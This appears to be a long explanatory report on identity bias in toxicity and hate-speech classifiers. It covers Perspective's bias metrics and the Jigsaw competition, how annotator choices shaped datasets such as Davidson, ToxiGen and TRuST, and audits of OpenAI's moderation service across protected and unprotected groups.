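| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | harmless comments that mention the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | toxic comments that mention the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

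Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 comments, of which 30 mention gay people. These numbers are invented:

| Comments | Number | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Background, toxic | 90 | 60 at 0.7, 30 at 0.9 |
| Background, non-toxic | 880 | all at 0.1 |
| Mentioning gay people, toxic | 10 | all at 0.95 |
| Mentioning gay people, non-toxic | 20 | 5 at 0.2, 15 at 0.8 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels 98.5% of the 1,000 comments correctly. Its overall AUC is 0.99. But all 15 of its mistakes are among the 20 harmless comments that mention gay people.

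The subgroup AUC is 1, because the toxic comments mentioning gay people all score higher than the harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares the 90 toxic background comments with the 20 harmless comments mentioning gay people, which makes 90 × 20 = 1,800 pairs. The five harmless comments at 0.2 score below all 90 toxic ones, which gives 450 correctly ordered pairs. The 15 at 0.8 score below only the 30 toxic comments at 0.9, which gives another 450. The BPSN AUC is therefore 900/1,800 = 0.5, the same as random guessing.

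Changing the threshold for all comments would not solve this. At 0.85, the site would spare the 15 harmless comments but miss 60 toxic ones. Using 0.85 only for comments that mention gay people would remove every error, but the site would need a way to recognise those comments and would be deliberately treating them differently.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model and to the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 in the first version to 0.91 in the sixth, and for "gay" it rose from 0.57 to 0.84. More often than not, the first version gave a harmless sentence with "homosexual" a higher score than a toxic sentence about someone else. Both versions had a subgroup AUC of at least 0.98 for these words, so testing only on sentences about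 gay people would have revealed almost no problem.

The improvement was smaller than it appears from the BPSN figures. Another measure in the same study compares harmless sentences only with each other. By that measure, a harmless sentence containing "gay" scored higher than one without it about 98% of the time in the first model and 97% in the sixth. The extra data reduced the amount by which the word raised a sentence's score, but the word still nearly always raised it.

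Borkan and colleagues also ran a harder test, on real comments. They collected about 1.8 million from online forums and had people label 450,000 of them for the identities they mentioned. Toxicity was again uneven. Of all comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 15% of those mentioning men, 23% of those mentioning heterosexuals and 28% of those mentioning gay people. The sixth model did better than the first on short comments, but about the same across comments of all lengths. It did no better on short comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples. Adding examples for a list of identity words seems to help the groups on the list, so someone still has to choose which groups to include.

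All three measures treat the human labels as correct. They cannot detect a bias that the annotators and the classifier share.

### The 2019 competition

Jigsaw released the comments for a public machine learning competition on the website Kaggle. Entrants received 1,804,874 comments for training, and the organisers kept two sets of 97,320 for testing, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. More than 3,000 teams took part.

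The scoring formula, which *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization* (2023) reproduces, combined the overall AUC with the three bias measures. Each of the four parts counted for a quarter. For each bias measure, the organisers calculated a value for every identity group and combined the values with a power mean:

M = ((1/N) Σ mₛᵖ)^(1/p)

Here mₛ is the value for group *s*, and N is the number of groups, which was nine according to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019). The competition set p at −5, which gives low values extra weight, so a team could not easily make up for poor results on one group with good results on the others. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91, but this formula gives 0.83.

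The nine groups included both men and women, and both white and Black people, so the contest rewarded equal performance for dominant and marginalised groups. Vasserman reports that the winners used BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, and gave extra weight in training to comments that mentioned identities. Their results were good evidence that developers could reduce the bias without losing overall accuracy, at least on comments like those in the training set.

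### What remained

Google had publicly acknowledged the problem by July 2018. In *Fairness matters*, Hutchinson (2018) wrote that Perspective might misclassify positive uses of words such as "gay" and "transgender", and announced Project Respect to collect more positive examples. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) still tested new models with identity templates and the BPSN and BNSP measures, but now did so in each language.

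Other tests found that the bias persisted in later models. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, a comment beginning "As a Black woman" scored 32% for toxicity, compared with 3% for one beginning "As a French man". Another harmless sentence, in which the speaker mentions being a gay man, scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. Many sites would leave up a comment that scores 30%, so the German score is more worrying.

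*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, September 2026), a replication that compared nine hate speech detectors, seems to show a much larger failure. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hate speech but wrongly flagged 508, so about 85% of its flags for this group were false positives. One text began "Gay people are awesome". All but one of the other detectors had the same problem.

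These figures probably overstate how badly Perspective performs in ordinary use. For each detector, Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced missed hate speech against false alarms across their data. They blamed these thresholds for the problem because it did not appear when they reran the test on the original study's results. The source of the 595 flagged texts is also unclear, because each of the study's two machine-written datasets had fewer than 500 texts about any one group. Still, the thresholds cannot be the whole explanation. Each detector used one threshold for all groups, and gay people were the group whose results differed drastically from the original study's, so harmless texts about them must have scored high enough to cross it.

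Outsiders can measure these differences but cannot explain them, because Jigsaw did not publish enough about its annotators and training data. It also retrained the models without publishing a log of the changes or letting researchers stay on a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which a later version of Perspective rescored a well-known set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. A finding about bias may therefore apply only to the version the researcher tested.

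### The closure

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons: advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. AI developers also used it to clean training data, so its errors may outlast the service in models trained on that data. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers study its past behaviour. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models, without which nobody will be able to run new identity swaps on Perspective.

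### The five test sentences

Perspective's definition does not decide whether a site removes a comment, so the table shows only whether each sentence fits the definition.

| Group | Toxic | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|
| Women | yes | yes |
| White men | yes | yes |
| Black children | yes | yes |
| Immigrants | yes | probably |
| Chess players | probably | probably not |

"[group] are disgusting" is rude whichever group it names, and it closely resembles the template that Dixon and colleagues labelled toxic for every identity. If the group is chess players, the insult might not make anyone leave a discussion, though it could on a chess forum. Under the annotators' looser instructions, rudeness alone was enough for a comment to count as toxic.

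## Labelled datasets: who judged the examples and which groups they cover

Jigsaw blamed Perspective's errors mainly on an imbalance in its training comments and found the labels accurate. In other datasets, the labels didn't match the definition given to annotators, or the choice of examples determined which groups were covered. Users of a dataset often can't check for either problem. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. For 23 of them the creators reported no definition, and for 78 they reported nothing about who the annotators were.

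### Three labels for 25,000 tweets

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) defined hate speech in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* as language that expresses hatred towards "a targeted group" or is intended to insult, humiliate or demean its members. They noted a consensus that hate speech targets disadvantaged groups, but their definition does not require the group to be disadvantaged or list any characteristics. Read literally, it therefore covers insults to members of any group, including an occupational group such as bankers.

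The researchers mainly wanted to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive. For example, people quote rap lyrics full of insults to women, and some Black users address friends with a reclaimed slur. The researchers therefore used three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither.

The dataset in "Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language" began with a list of terms from Hatebase, a website where internet users record hate speech. The researchers found 33,458 Twitter users who had used these terms, collected 85.4 million of their tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. Workers on CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks, received the paper's definition of hate speech and a warning that no word, however offensive, was enough on its own to make a tweet hate speech. At least three workers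 labelled each tweet, and the majority's answer became the label. Majorities labelled 76% of the tweets offensive and 5% hate speech. All the workers who judged a tweet agreed that it was hate speech in 1.3% of cases.

The workers also tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hate speech but words that degrade women as merely offensive, although the definition treats all groups alike. This finding comes from reading examples, and some of the sexist tweets quoted lyrics, which the researchers had not meant to count as hate speech. Other labels were plainly wrong. Workers classified a tweet calling for a boycott of the "redskins" football team over its name as hate speech, apparently because it contained the name. They missed a tweet that said white people needed guns against "subhuman trash".

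A classifier trained on these labels found 61% of the tweets labelled as hate speech, but only 44% of the tweets it flagged had that label. It mistook 5% of the offensive tweets for hate speech. Because the dataset had about 13 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones, these mistakes outnumbered the correct flags.

### African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether the labels depended on the speaker's dialect, focusing on African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. Twitter doesn't record users' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from 60 million tweets and census data.

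In the Davidson data, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" and at −0.06 with "hate speech". In a second dataset, of about 100,000 tweets, it correlated at 0.36 with "abusive". The tweets in African American English may really have been ruder, especially in a sample chosen by searching for offensive terms, so these correlations alone don't prove bias. Sap and colleagues assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

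They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its false positives for the two dialects:

| Training data | Wrongly assigned label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Second dataset | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second dataset | hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The classifier trained on the Davidson data was biased against African American English mainly in its use of the "offensive" label. A site that used it to remove only hate speech would have avoided most of this bias, but a site that also removed tweets labelled offensive would have deleted nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect.

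The pattern also appeared in a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their own race. The classifier trained on the Davidson data was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the user was Black, and this comparison doesn't rely on the dialect model. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reported systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

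In an experiment, Sap and colleagues had workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat this as a clue to the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely race directly. "No" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The mean ratings for tweets in African American English were:

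| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Does it offend you? | 0.33 | no significant change | 0.25 |

The words were the same in all three conditions, so the ratings depended partly on what workers assumed about the speaker. The lower ratings are not necessarily correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have been lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. But the change was easy to make, and it moved the ratings in the direction that speakers of the dialect would probably consider right.

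Lists of protected groups do not address dialect bias, which affects whose speech gets flagged, because the lists determine whom people may not attack.

### What annotators believe

Hiring more Black annotators might change the labels less than expected. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Black annotators rated anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did, with mean ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

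Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better. Rating these posts as racist correlated at −0.57 with scores on a scale of racist beliefs, −0.44 with political conservatism and +0.53 with the belief that hate speech does harm.

The first of these correlations is partly built into the study, because the scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and some of the posts express those attitudes. In one, the writer asked why there was no white history month. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. This is still a problem for a dataset, because a researcher who recruits annotators without asking about their beliefs doesn't know which side of that disagreement will determine the label.

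Raters' racist beliefs correlated weakly (0.09) with rating posts in African American English as racist. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated posts in this dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist.

### ToxiGen and its 13 groups

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the examples in *ToxiGen*. They wanted to stop classifiers from treating the mention of a minority as a sign of abuse, as Perspective had done, and to teach them to recognise hostility that contains no slurs or swearing. The dataset contains 274,186 statements, with roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 benign ones for each group.

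The groups are Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. For each group, the researchers collected 20 to 50 benign sentences and a similar set of toxic ones. They showed GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, five sentences from one set and had it write another in the same style. For about 14,000 statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that the classifier would misjudge.

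Hartvigsen and colleagues say they left out identities that are "historically the agents of oppression", such as whiteness and heterosexuality, because they want to shift power towards the targets of oppression. Their selection reflects an American view of who is oppressed. It includes Chinese people, for instance, who are a minority in the United States but not in China.

Reddit's June 2020 rule said outright that majorities had no protection. ToxiGen has no such rule, but it also has no sentences written to be about men or white people, whether hostile or friendly. A classifier trained on it alone gets no direct evidence about insults to men. A test based on it gives those insults no weight. Suppose a developer scores a classifier by its average accuracy on the 13 groups:

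score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₃) / 13

If a test contains no insults to men, a classifier that misses every such insult can score as well as one that catches them all. A developer who picks models by this score is in effect using an asymmetric definition of toxicity that nobody wrote down. The choice of groups is reasonable for extra training data, since the groups covered suffer most from false positives, but less so for a general test of toxicity, because nobody can tell from the score what the test left out.

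The labels are also unreliable, because each statement inherited its label from the prompt. When annotators checked 8,960 statements, they judged only 58% of those from toxic prompts to be toxic, or 67% where the classifier had steered the wording. They judged at least 90% of statements from benign prompts to be non-toxic. The annotators made mistakes too. They missed the toxicity of a message praising MGTOW, a misogynistic online movement, probably because they didn't recognise the name. Of the 51 annotators, about two identified as Asian and three as LGBTQ+.

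### Testing language models with ToxiGen

Researchers have since used ToxiGen's statements to test how well language models and moderation tools recognise toxicity. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2,520 of these statements about eight of the groups and had three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rate each one. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, including versions that placed the statement in an invented conversation. Outsiders usually saw more harm than members did, notably in statements about women and LGBTQ+ people, but less in statements about Asians.

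Suvarna and colleagues treated the members' ratings as correct. By that standard, existing systems, including OpenAI's moderation service, were right 63.6% of the time on average. About 60% of the posts were non-toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right almost as often.

*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) tested several language models on a mixed dataset, 40% of it from ToxiGen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that generation were correct about 70–78% of the time, and a much smaller classifier trained on the data reached 79%. Accuracy was about 20% higher on the machine-written statements than on the human-written ones, so a good result on ToxiGen probably overstates how well a system handles real posts.

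### Merging the definitions

Atil and colleagues built the TRuST dataset for these tests by combining ToxiGen with four other datasets, for a total of nearly 300,000 texts. They wrote a single definition of toxicity that covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. After three rounds of training, six students relabelled about 11,500 texts. The researchers found ToxiGen's original labels particularly noisy.

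TRuST has separate categories for white people and men as targets, which makes it more symmetric than ToxiGen. The students judged 46% of the texts about white people toxic, compared with 48% for men, 51% for women and 75% for Black people. A classifier could therefore again learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The test set has only 21 texts about white people and nine about men. Nine texts are too few to show whether a model protects men and women equally well, because a single mistake changes the accuracy by 11 percentage points.

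Others have merged datasets without relabelling them. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines 16 datasets and counts "offensive" as "hate", which its authors acknowledge is a simplification. One of the 16, AHSD, is probably the Davidson dataset. Counting "offensive" as "hate" raises the share of hateful tweets in the Davidson data from about 6% to 83% and carries the dialect bias in the "offensive" label into the "hate" label.

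Relabelling merged datasets is safer than keeping their original labels, but it is expensive. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that labels in large merged collections often didn't fit the paper's own definition, so three annotators judged each text again, with "unsure" as an option. *To Jev or Not?* avoids this mismatch by keeping four datasets separate and judging each by its own rules. This seems the best option for a test, because a model can then apply each definition correctly without having to match an average of several.

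Merging datasets can't make up for missing coverage when few of them include a group. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), a review of 492 datasets, found that 38% included race as a target, 35% gender and 19% political affiliation, which most platforms leave out of their lists of protected groups. Few datasets included age, which makes it hard to test classifiers on hate against a group such as Black children.

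### Keeping the disagreement

A majority vote gives a post the same label whether annotators split two to one or agree unanimously. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset with labels much like Davidson's. They found that 42.6% of disagreements were between "hate" and "offensive", modestly more than the third expected if disagreements were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels. Classifiers were right on about 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed.

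An alternative is to predict each annotator's answer separately, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) does. It notes that a majority vote can hide the views of groups with few annotators, such as older adults judging remarks about age. But when Muhumuza and colleagues tried a model of this kind, the gap between agreed and disputed posts grew from 22 to 28 percentage points. The model was less confident in its mistakes, though, which would help a site decide which posts to send to a human reviewer.

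*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 datasets. These methods are meant to preserve minority opinions, but they did worse for annotators who often disagreed with others. How many ratings a person had supplied made no clear difference, so collecting more from the dissenters may not help.

### Whose judgment should count

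Members of a targeted group often know what a phrase means and how it is used, but they don't all judge it the same way. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities had reclaimed. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so it can't represent these communities, but it does show that two annotators from the same community may give opposite labels.

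People may also be more likely to report abuse when it targets their own side. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3% of abuse aimed at their own group and 49.4% of equivalent abuse aimed at the other. By contrast, outsiders in the study by Suvarna and colleagues usually saw more harm than group members did, possibly because they had to guess whether a post was toxic to someone else and overestimated the offence. The workers in the dialect experiment also thought tweets were more likely to offend somebody than to offend them personally.

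A representative sample of annotators arguably reflects a platform's users better, but it gives small groups little influence. Suppose that 13% of annotators are Black, as in the study of 641 people, and that three annotators chosen at random judge each post. About 66% of posts (0.87³) would have no Black annotator, and about 5% would have a Black majority. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to correct for this by identifying the group a text targets and predicting how its members would rate it. Their model was 22% better than the baseline at predicting individual ratings, though it is limited by the few ratings that members of small groups supply.

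Trained annotators are more likely to apply a rule as written. According to Chance and colleagues, Zeerak Waseem found that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do. But training doesn't guarantee agreement. TRuST's six students had an agreement score of 0.56 for toxicity, while ToxiGen's online workers scored 0.64 on the same kind of scale, though with different texts. Wang and colleagues also warn that strict guidelines pass on the values of whoever wrote them.

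Trained annotators still seem the best choice for a platform with a written rule, because the label should record whether a post breaks that rule. Members of the targeted groups should help write the guidance and judge posts whose meaning outsiders are likely to miss. Their ratings should count for more when the definition depends on a post's effect, as Perspective's does, because they know best whether a post would make them leave a discussion.

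Asking members of a targeted group to judge the examples doesn't determine which groups to protect. Researchers could ask men about insults to men, but Suvarna and colleagues applied this approach only to groups with a history of being targeted.

### The five test sentences

The first and last columns apply the written definitions, and the middle one shows whether ToxiGen's design allows for the sentence.

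| Group | Davidson: hate speech? | Could ToxiGen contain it? | TRuST: toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | yes | yes | yes |
| White men | yes | no | yes |
| Black children | yes | yes | yes |
| Immigrants | yes | no | probably |
| Chess players | yes, read literally | no | unclear |

ToxiGen has no prompts for white men, immigrants or chess players, so a sentence like "Immigrants are disgusting" could appear only if GPT-3 strayed from the group in its prompt. It sometimes did, and in a check of the ordinary statements, about a fifth did not mention the intended group. The prompts about Black people could produce "Black children are disgusting", and those about Mexicans could produce "Mexican immigrants are disgusting".

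## OpenAI's moderation service: hate for protected groups, harassment for the rest

OpenAI offers developers a free service that scores text for hate, harassment, violence and other problems. It has a written list of protected characteristics, as Facebook does, and outsiders can test its classifier, as they can with Perspective, to check whether the scores follow the list. Three audits found large differences between groups, and the list explains only some of these differences.

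### One insult, two categories

A developer sends a text to the service and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, a yes-or-no verdict on each, and an overall flag that is on if any verdict is yes. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, defines hate by eight characteristics: caste, disability status, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race, religion and sexual orientation. Hateful content about "non-protected groups (e.g., chess players)" counts as harassment, a category that covers abuse of "any target". Hate and harassment each have a more serious version for threats.

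The list covers every race and gender, so hatred of men or white people counts as hate. It omits age, immigration status, political affiliation, body weight and social class. Read literally, the definition therefore treats hatred of refugees or the elderly as harassment, though OpenAI's example of an unprotected group, chess players, makes the omissions look harmless.

How much the distinction matters depends on how a developer uses the service. A site that relies on the overall flag would treat insults to women and to chess players the same way, while a site that removes only hate would leave up the insults to chess players. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, also shows developers how to go beyond users' posts and request the same scores for a prompt and a language model's answer to it.

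### Training the classifier

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI built the first version. The researchers started from a GPT language model and trained it to give a separate score for each category. Annotators labelled the training texts using these grades for hate:

| Grade | Content | Counts as hate? |
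|---|---|---|
| H2 | threats and calls for violence | yes |
| H1 | derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | yes |
| H0.a | neutral statements that mention a group | no |
| H0.b | hate speech in a context that changes its meaning, such as a quotation with commentary | no |

The two H0 grades covered counter-speech and harmless sentences about a group, both of which annotators were told to accept. The paper describes hate as abuse of "specific chosen groups" but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether annotators used the eight characteristics or a narrower list.

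Only 0.17% of texts in a random sample from OpenAI's customers were hateful. The researchers therefore also selected texts that the current classifier scored highly and texts with uncertain scores, near 0.5, which raised the share of hateful texts to 3.09%. This method could make the classifier less fair. If an early version gave insults about men scores near 0, annotators would rarely see those insults, and later versions would have few such examples to learn from.

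Early versions also mistook a group's name for a sign of abuse, as Perspective had. One classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers responded by filling templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object. The sentence was a hateful example when its subject was Latinos and a harmless one when its subject was a "black blanket", so the classifier had to consider the insult and its target together to get both right.

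Markov and colleagues measured the effect of adding training data using average precision. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and average precision summarises it over all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public texts scored 0.417 for hate. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from customers raised it to 0.843.

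The first of these increases is weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers also used a technique for adapting the classifier to customers' text, adding the synthetic examples lowered average precision from 0.491 to 0.476. Average precision also measures accuracy on hate as a whole, so it doesn't show how much less the word "black" raised the score. Markov and colleagues say only that the bias fell "to some degree", and they acknowledge that the word "gay" could still raise the score.

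The published examples also depart from OpenAI's definition, which separates protected groups from other groups, such as chess players. The examples contrast people with blankets, so a classifier trained on them could learn that any insult to people is hate.

Some of the training data was labeled using a different list of protected groups from OpenAI's. The classifier treated the phrase "all immigrants." as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training texts that contained it were hateful. Those texts came from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. One of them, a question about why all immigrants are "repulsive", was labeled as hate, although OpenAI's list does not include immigration status.

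OpenAI has published little since then about how the service treats different groups. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2024, warns that the model may still be biased, but its only figures on bias are 0.417 and 0.551, from the earlier version. The newer model's average precision is 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment. The first version scored 0.797 and 0.619 on what appears to be the same public test set, so detection of harassment seems to have improved substantially, while detection of hate barely changed.

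### Before there was a harassment category

In January 2023 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, tested how the service scored insults to different groups. He described the test in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences for each of 78 group names, then compared the groups' average hate scores. Disabled, Black and gay people ranked near the top, and Republicans and wealthy people ranked at the bottom.

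Rozado concluded that the service often, though not always, gave more protection to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. But the service had no harassment category at the time. Markov and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still improving that category and would release it later. OpenAI's launch announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, mentioned only sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm.

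The harassment category was still missing on 15 June 2023, when Clay (2023) reproduced OpenAI's documentation and a sample of the service's output in *Using OpenAI Moderation Endpoint To Dectect Not Moderation Content*. The documentation's definition of hate described abuse of chess players as "not covered by this category". Output that luizmarcus (2023) posted on GitHub on 21 October includes the harassment category. The list of eight characteristics is probably older than the June documentation, because an undated copy on the Chinese-language page *适度* has the same list but does not mention chess players, which suggests that OpenAI added that sentence later.

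An insult to Republicans therefore had no category of its own when Rozado ran the tests. If the classifier had applied the list perfectly, the insult would have had a hate score near 0, and the same insult to Black people would have scored near 1. The list also explains some results that Rozado treats as exceptions. The service gave little protection to elderly, poor and less educated people. These groups are disadvantaged but not on the list, so the list predicts their scores better than a left-wing view of who is vulnerable does.

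Other gaps are harder to explain. In this table, rank 1 is the group with the highest average hate score:

| Comparison | Covered by the list? | Rank out of 78 | Can the list explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blacks" and "Republicans" | only the first | 2 and 77 | yes, at least partly |
| "Women" and "Men" | both | 21 and 51 | no |
| "Democrats" and "Republicans" | neither | 72 and 77 | no |
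| "Fat people" and "Men" | only the second | 15 and 51 | no, it predicts the reverse |
| "Blacks" and "African Americans" | both | 2 and 19 | no |

The last comparison is the clearest sign that the classifier reacted to particular words, because the two names mostly refer to the same people. Whether a sentence was about women or men accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores among those sentences. The rest came from other differences between the sentences, such as the adjective.

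The political results are Rozado's best evidence of a left-wing slant. The report compares six pairs of political terms, such as "liberals" and "conservatives", and the left-wing term had the higher hate score in every pair. The list of protected groups can't explain this, because it includes neither side. But the gaps between the parties were fairly small, and party terms accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The charts also show average scores, so readers can't tell from them how many more insults to Republicans a site would have left up.

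Even the gap between Black people and Republicans may not come entirely from the list. White people offer a way to divide it, because race is on the list. If *s* is a group's average hate score, then:

s(Black) − s(Republican) = [s(Black) − s(white)] + [s(white) − s(Republican)]

Suppose the three averages are 0.8 for Black people, 0.6 for white people and 0.2 for Republicans (invented figures). The gap between Black people and Republicans is 0.6, made up of 0.2 between Black and white people and 0.4 between white people and Republicans. The list of protected groups can't explain the 0.2, because it protects both Black and white people. It may explain the 0.4, although the training data could also have contributed. Both gaps appeared in Rozado's test, where white people ranked 25th, between the other two groups.

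### Comparing groups that are both on the list

The gap between women and men could have several causes. The training texts may have included more hateful comments about women than about men, or annotators may have judged insults to men more leniently. The "specific chosen groups" in the labelling instructions may have included women but not men. The adjectives may also contribute, since "hysterical" is an old stereotype of women but not of men, and H1 covers derogatory stereotypes. Harmless sentences avoid this problem with the adjectives because they contain no insult whose meaning could change with the group.

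Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used such sentences in an audit of services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and of Perspective. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. In one experiment they replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant groups, such as "gay" with "straight". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from the dataset HateXplain.

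OpenAI's list covers both groups in pairs such as women and men, Black and white people, and Muslims and Christians, so it can't explain a difference within them. Hartmann and colleagues also took the highest score from the relevant categories of each service, which presumably removed any effect of the boundary between hate and harassment. They illustrate the method with the sentence "Being [group] is fun", using average scores across the services:

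| Marginalised group | Score | Dominant group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 |
| Female | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 |
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 |

Across all the sentences, LGBTQIA+ people had the largest disadvantage. The word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than its counterpart. The disadvantages for women and Black people were small, and sentences about Asian and Latino people often scored lower than those about white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five.

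These results are compatible with Rozado's. OpenAI may have improved the classifier in the intervening year, or the classifier may have reacted to "women" mainly when an insult followed. The gap Rozado found between women and men still has to be explained by the training data or the labelling, but it is poor evidence that the service later flagged harmless sentences about women more often than harmless ones about men.

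OpenAI's errors also depended on the kind of text. On HateXplain, which contains many explicit slurs, the service missed 9% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged 41% of the others. On a dataset of implied stereotypes, it missed 53% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. In a sample of the mistakes that Hartmann and colleagues read, 15% of OpenAI's false positives were neutral mentions of a group and 10% were reclaimed slurs. Both are real errors under the written definition.

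Another 5% were abuse of targets that the researchers did not consider protected. They counted these as mistakes because they were testing for hate speech, but such abuse is harassment under OpenAI's taxonomy, so the service may have been right to flag it. In a further 10%, the researchers thought the text was hateful and the dataset's label was wrong.

### What 125 groups show about the list

An audit that includes many unlisted groups is a better test of the list's effect. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Each group appeared in 7,668 hostile sentences, built from "all" or "some", the group's name, an insult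 and often a call to action. The other sentences were positive or neutral.

The average scores for the hostile sentences, over all seven systems, were:

| Category | Average score | On OpenAI's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | yes |
| Race | 0.786 | yes |
| Gender | 0.769 | yes |
| Religion | 0.737 | yes |
| Disability | 0.719 | yes |
| Occupation | 0.696 | no |
| Migration | 0.686 | no |
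| Age | 0.599 | no |
| Class | 0.576 | no |
| Ideology | 0.557 | no |
| Education | 0.557 | no |
| Interest groups | 0.500 | no |

Every category on OpenAI's list scored higher than every category not on it. The list can't fully explain this, because six of the seven systems don't use it. Perspective's definition names no group, and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech. Those models may have learned a similar list from public writing about discrimination.

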